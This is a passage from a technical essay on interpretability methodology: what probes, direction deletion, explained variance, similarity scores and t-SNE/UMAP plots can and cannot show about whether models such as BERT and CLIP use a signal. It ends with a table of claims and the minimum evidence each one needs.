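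The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. The figures above are for visible words. When BERT was predicting a hidden word, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it means that a finding of "not used" holds only for the task tested.

The six properties Elazar and colleagues tested are too few to show whether a property's probe accuracy predicts how much deleting it harms word prediction. They report almost no rank correlation between the two (about 0.09), but raw accuracies aren't comparable across properties, because always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% for named entities and only 11.4% for grammatical relations. Subtracting this baseline from each accuracy raises the correlation to 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better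 evidence that a probe can read a property the model doesn't use.

Other studies in Belinkov's review found that models did use properties that probes could read. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's internal states, and the model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract. High probe accuracy is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a property, and it may make a positive result more likely.

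In Stojnić and colleagues' experiments with cameras and captions, too, probe accuracy was a less clear guide than distraction.

### A failed probe doesn't show absence

A linear probe can do no better than chance on information that the model uses, even when the model's own readout is linear. This contradicts Elazar and colleagues, who say that a model can't be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance. In the invented example below, a compression setting moves the embeddings of forest and snow photographs in opposite directions along an axis.

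| Photograph | Coordinate on axis 1 | Coordinate on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| forest, setting A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| forest, setting B | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| snow, setting A | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| snow, setting B | −0.1 | 0.1 |

With equal numbers of the four kinds of photograph, a linear probe trained by logistic regression to tell setting A from setting B has zero weight on both axes and performs at chance. No straight line can classify more than three of the four kinds correctly, though separate probes for forest and snow photographs would each be perfect. If the text embedding for "wolf" has a positive coordinate on axis 2, switching from setting B to A raises the "wolf" score of every forest photograph and lowers that of every snow photograph, so the answers depend on the setting even though the single probe fails.

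*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use information that is deliberately hard to read. The paper adds that this is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason why learned systems tend towards simpler formats. The example shows that a failed probe can't prove that information is absent, but it doesn't make hidden codes likely in CLIP.

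A failed probe is more informative if the researchers know what it could have detected. They could add a trace of known strength to some of the images, weaken it until the probe fails, and report the weakest trace it detected. The original failure would then rule out traces of that kind at or above that strength, but not other kinds.

### Equally important features with unequal variance

Lampinen and colleagues tested step 2 with networks whose correct computation they knew. In one experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two independent features, one on each of its two outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. On a plot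 of the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters separated by the easy feature, and the hard one had no clear effect.

The order of learning explains part of the gap in explained variance between easy and hard features. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The network can also represent a hard feature in more ways, which can spread the feature's variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned them all perfectly.

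Simple features don't always explain more variance than complex ones in image models, so we can't correct for these effects by assuming that they do. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of network to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour was the easiest for both to learn. It also explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets.

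Both features in the first network also affected its output. Moving the vectors along one feature's direction could reverse the output for that feature without changing the output for the other. Smaller moves were enough for the hard feature, so a low-variance signal may be easier to disturb.

#### Comparing two models

Representational similarity analysis gives two models a high score if they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. A network trained on both an easy feature and a hard one scored as very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same several hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features. Neither a high nor a low score therefore shows whether two systems compute the same things. Lampinen and colleagues draw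 the same conclusion for comparisons between neural networks and brains.

The same problem could affect a comparison of CLIP with SigLIP. If the inputs mix images and texts, both models will group images with images and texts with texts, which could produce a high score even if the models represent content differently. Comparing the models separately on images and on texts would avoid this.

#### In defence of studying representations

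Lampinen and colleagues still defend this kind of analysis, but they object to treating the visible features as the complete set. The easy feature that stands out in their plots does affect the output, and the two-feature network resembles the easy-feature networks because they share a computation. Ignoring variance would also be a mistake, because most directions may be noise. In their small network, only two dimensions affect the output.

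Separately trained systems often develop similar representations. The more optimistic explanation is that the need for efficient computation, the demands of the task and the way networks learn may leave few workable solutions, in which case the similarity would reflect something real about how the systems work. But the similarity could also come mainly from easy features that every system learns.

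Many researchers, including Lampinen and colleagues, pragmatically treat a pattern as a representation if one can reliably decode the information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. Requiring both kinds of evidence avoids the leap in step 3.

The importance of a signal's share of the variance also depends on how the embeddings are used. A trained classifier can give a large weight to a component with little variance, but a nearest-neighbour search can't reweight components. The average squared distance between two random embeddings is twice their total variance, so a signal with 20% of the variance also accounts for 20% of the average squared distance. Variance is therefore better evidence of influence on a nearest-neighbour search than on a trained classifier. Even for a search, it isn't enough to establish influence, because the ranking depends on small differences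 among the closest candidates.

Crabbé and colleagues take the readout into account when they study the unusually large coordinates in robust CLIP models. A classifier could give such coordinates no weight at all, so they score each direction $v_i$ by how much both the classifier and the encoder emphasise it:

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\times\text{average of }|\cos(v_i,h)|$$

Here $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of the classifier's weights along $v_i$, and $h$ is an image's representation. Every robust CLIP model had at least one direction that scored far above the average. The non-robust CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions did too, so having such a direction doesn't show that a model is robust.

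This score is better than size alone, but it can still be high for a direction that hardly affects the answer. The classifier's weights are the embeddings of the class names. If their average similarity is 0.7, the direction of their mean holds at least 70% of the classifier's total squared weight. But this direction raises all the class scores by similar amounts, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting the mean class embedding from each one before computing the score would fix this.

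### What t-SNE and UMAP plots preserve

Both methods draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions by trying to keep neighbours together. In t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, the probability that point $i$ has point $j$ as a neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|z_i-z_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The method then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. It heavily penalises separating true neighbours but only lightly penalises errors in the distances between faraway points.

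The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The size of a cluster in the plot is therefore weak evidence of its spread. Suppose two clusters are far apart and identical except that one is ten times as wide. The widths $\sigma_i$ in the larger cluster will also be ten times as large, so the probabilities will be the same and the plot can show two clusters of equal size.

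The distance between clusters in the plot is also unreliable. With $\sigma_i=0.1$, the numerator is about $10^{-8}$ for a point 0.6 away and $10^{-31}$ for a point 1.2 away. Both are effectively zero compared with 0.61 for a neighbour 0.1 away, so the plot contains almost no information about which gap is wider.

UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, weights each link relative to local distances, and then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim acknowledge that UMAP gives up global structure to preserve local structure. In CLIP, almost all of an image's nearest neighbours are other images, so UMAP may not link any images to texts. The plotted distance between the image and text clouds then depends mostly on the starting layout and the repulsion. Two models with distances of 0.8 and 1.2 between their image and text centroids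 could produce plots that look the same.

These plots are still useful for suggesting a hypothesis or illustrating a measurement. Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim used theirs to guess that images in CLIP's embedding space lie closer to other images than to their own captions, then compared the distances between matching pairs. Stojnić and colleagues used t-SNE to plot two classes of photographs, each saved with two JPEG settings. The points grouped mainly by class for the model trained on ordinary ImageNet, but they grouped by setting for the model trained with each class tied to one setting. This agrees with the interference that Stojnić and colleagues measured separately, which a plot of two classes couldn't have established because other pairs might give a different result.

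### What deleting a direction can get wrong

Changing embeddings gives better evidence that a model uses a feature than reading the feature from them, but deleting a feature can also remove other information. To delete grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. This lowered word prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but removing as many random dimensions also lowered it to 12.3%, so the result shows little about whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

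They therefore added another control, in which they deleted a property, gave BERT the correct label for it as an extra input, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech, 92.7% for fine ones and 73.8% for grammatical relations.

Adding the labels and retraining without deleting anything raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original 94%, so the right baseline is roughly 97% to 98%. Measured against that, accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but fell about 5 points short for fine ones and more than 20 points short for grammatical relations. The last two deletions therefore removed other useful information too. For camera traces, one could delete the camera direction, give a classifier the true camera as an extra input and check whether its accuracy recovers.

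A deletion can also create a dependence that wasn't there before. Suppose that an embedding's coordinate on axis 1 is 0.1 for phone pictures and −0.1 for others, and that the class scores don't depend on axis 1. They do depend on axis 2, but every picture has a coordinate of 0 there. The camera therefore has no effect on the answers. Now delete the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

| Picture | Before deletion | After deletion |
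|---|---|---|
| phone | (0.1, 0) | (0.05, −0.05) |
| other camera | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.05, 0.05) |

After the deletion, the coordinate on axis 2 differs between cameras, so the class scores do too. The encoder never produces vectors like these, and the answers change only because the deletion moves information from an unused axis to a used one. Someone searching for the direction whose deletion most affects the answers would choose the diagonal over axis 1, because deleting axis 1 has no effect.

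Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of illusion in 2023 for patching, which replaces a vector's coordinate along a direction with the coordinate from another input. Wu and colleagues replied that even reasonable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both groups were discussing changes inside language models, whose effects on the output are hard to trace. The effects are easier to trace in CLIP, because adding $\delta$ to an image embedding changes its dot product with a text embedding $t$ by exactly $\delta\cdot t$. We can therefore calculate which coordinates caused the change in the dot product and check whether their new values occur in real embeddings.

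The best check for file settings is to compare deleting a direction from the embedding with changing the setting in the input. If deleting a "compression direction" changes the answers but re-saving the photographs with different compression does not, the deletion probably affected something other than compression.

Changing the input can also alter two things at once. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, in which a language model is given a cue naming one answer and must then justify that answer. Switching the cue to another option changes both which option it names and whether it agrees with the answer to be justified, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Changing the camera, as in PairCams, has the same problem.

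An intervention can confirm that a signal matters, but not that researchers have found all the signals that do. Researchers usually choose which directions to test by using principal components, regression or clustering, so they may never test low-variance signals. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause.

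### From use to errors

Even if a model uses a signal, most of its errors may have other causes, as Rubinstein and colleagues' cut-out animals suggested for backgrounds.

One can estimate how many errors a signal causes by neutralising it and counting how many errors disappear. Suppose a model gets 100 photographs wrong, and re-saving them with a neutral compression setting corrects 30. Re-saving changes the pixels slightly whatever the setting, so the comparison needs a control. If re-saving the photographs with their original settings corrects 10, the setting accounts for about 20 of the errors. One should also count the right answers that become wrong.

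The shares of errors attributed to each cause needn't add up to 100%, because an error can have more than one necessary cause. Removing the compression trace would have corrected the husky's label, and so would using a better-trained encoder that scored "husky" 0.01 higher.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The embeddings encode the signal | A probe beats chance on new data and beats controls for memorisation and related content | High accuracy alone |
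| Training taught the encoder to record it | The probe also does better than on an untrained encoder | Comparison with chance |
| The embeddings don't contain more than a small trace of a given kind | Several kinds of probe fail, but detect an added trace of that kind above a stated strength | One failed linear probe |
| The signal is dominant | Its share of the variance in the full vectors, for a stated mix of data | Separate clusters in a UMAP or t-SNE plot |
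| Two models work in similar ways | Their answers change similarly when the same features of the input change | A high similarity score between their embeddings |
| The model's answers depend on the signal | Changing the signal with content fixed changes the answers more than a comparable control change does, for a named readout | High probe accuracy or a large share of variance |
| The effect works through a particular direction | Deleting it has the effect predicted from changing the input, other directions don't, and the altered vectors stay in the normal range | Lower accuracy after deletion |
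| The signal is a shortcut | The answers depend on it, it predicted the right answer in training, and accuracy falls when that correlation breaks | Lower accuracy on unfamiliar data |
| The signal explains the errors | The share of errors that disappear when the signal is neutral, minus the share that disappear under a control | Evidence that the model uses the signal |
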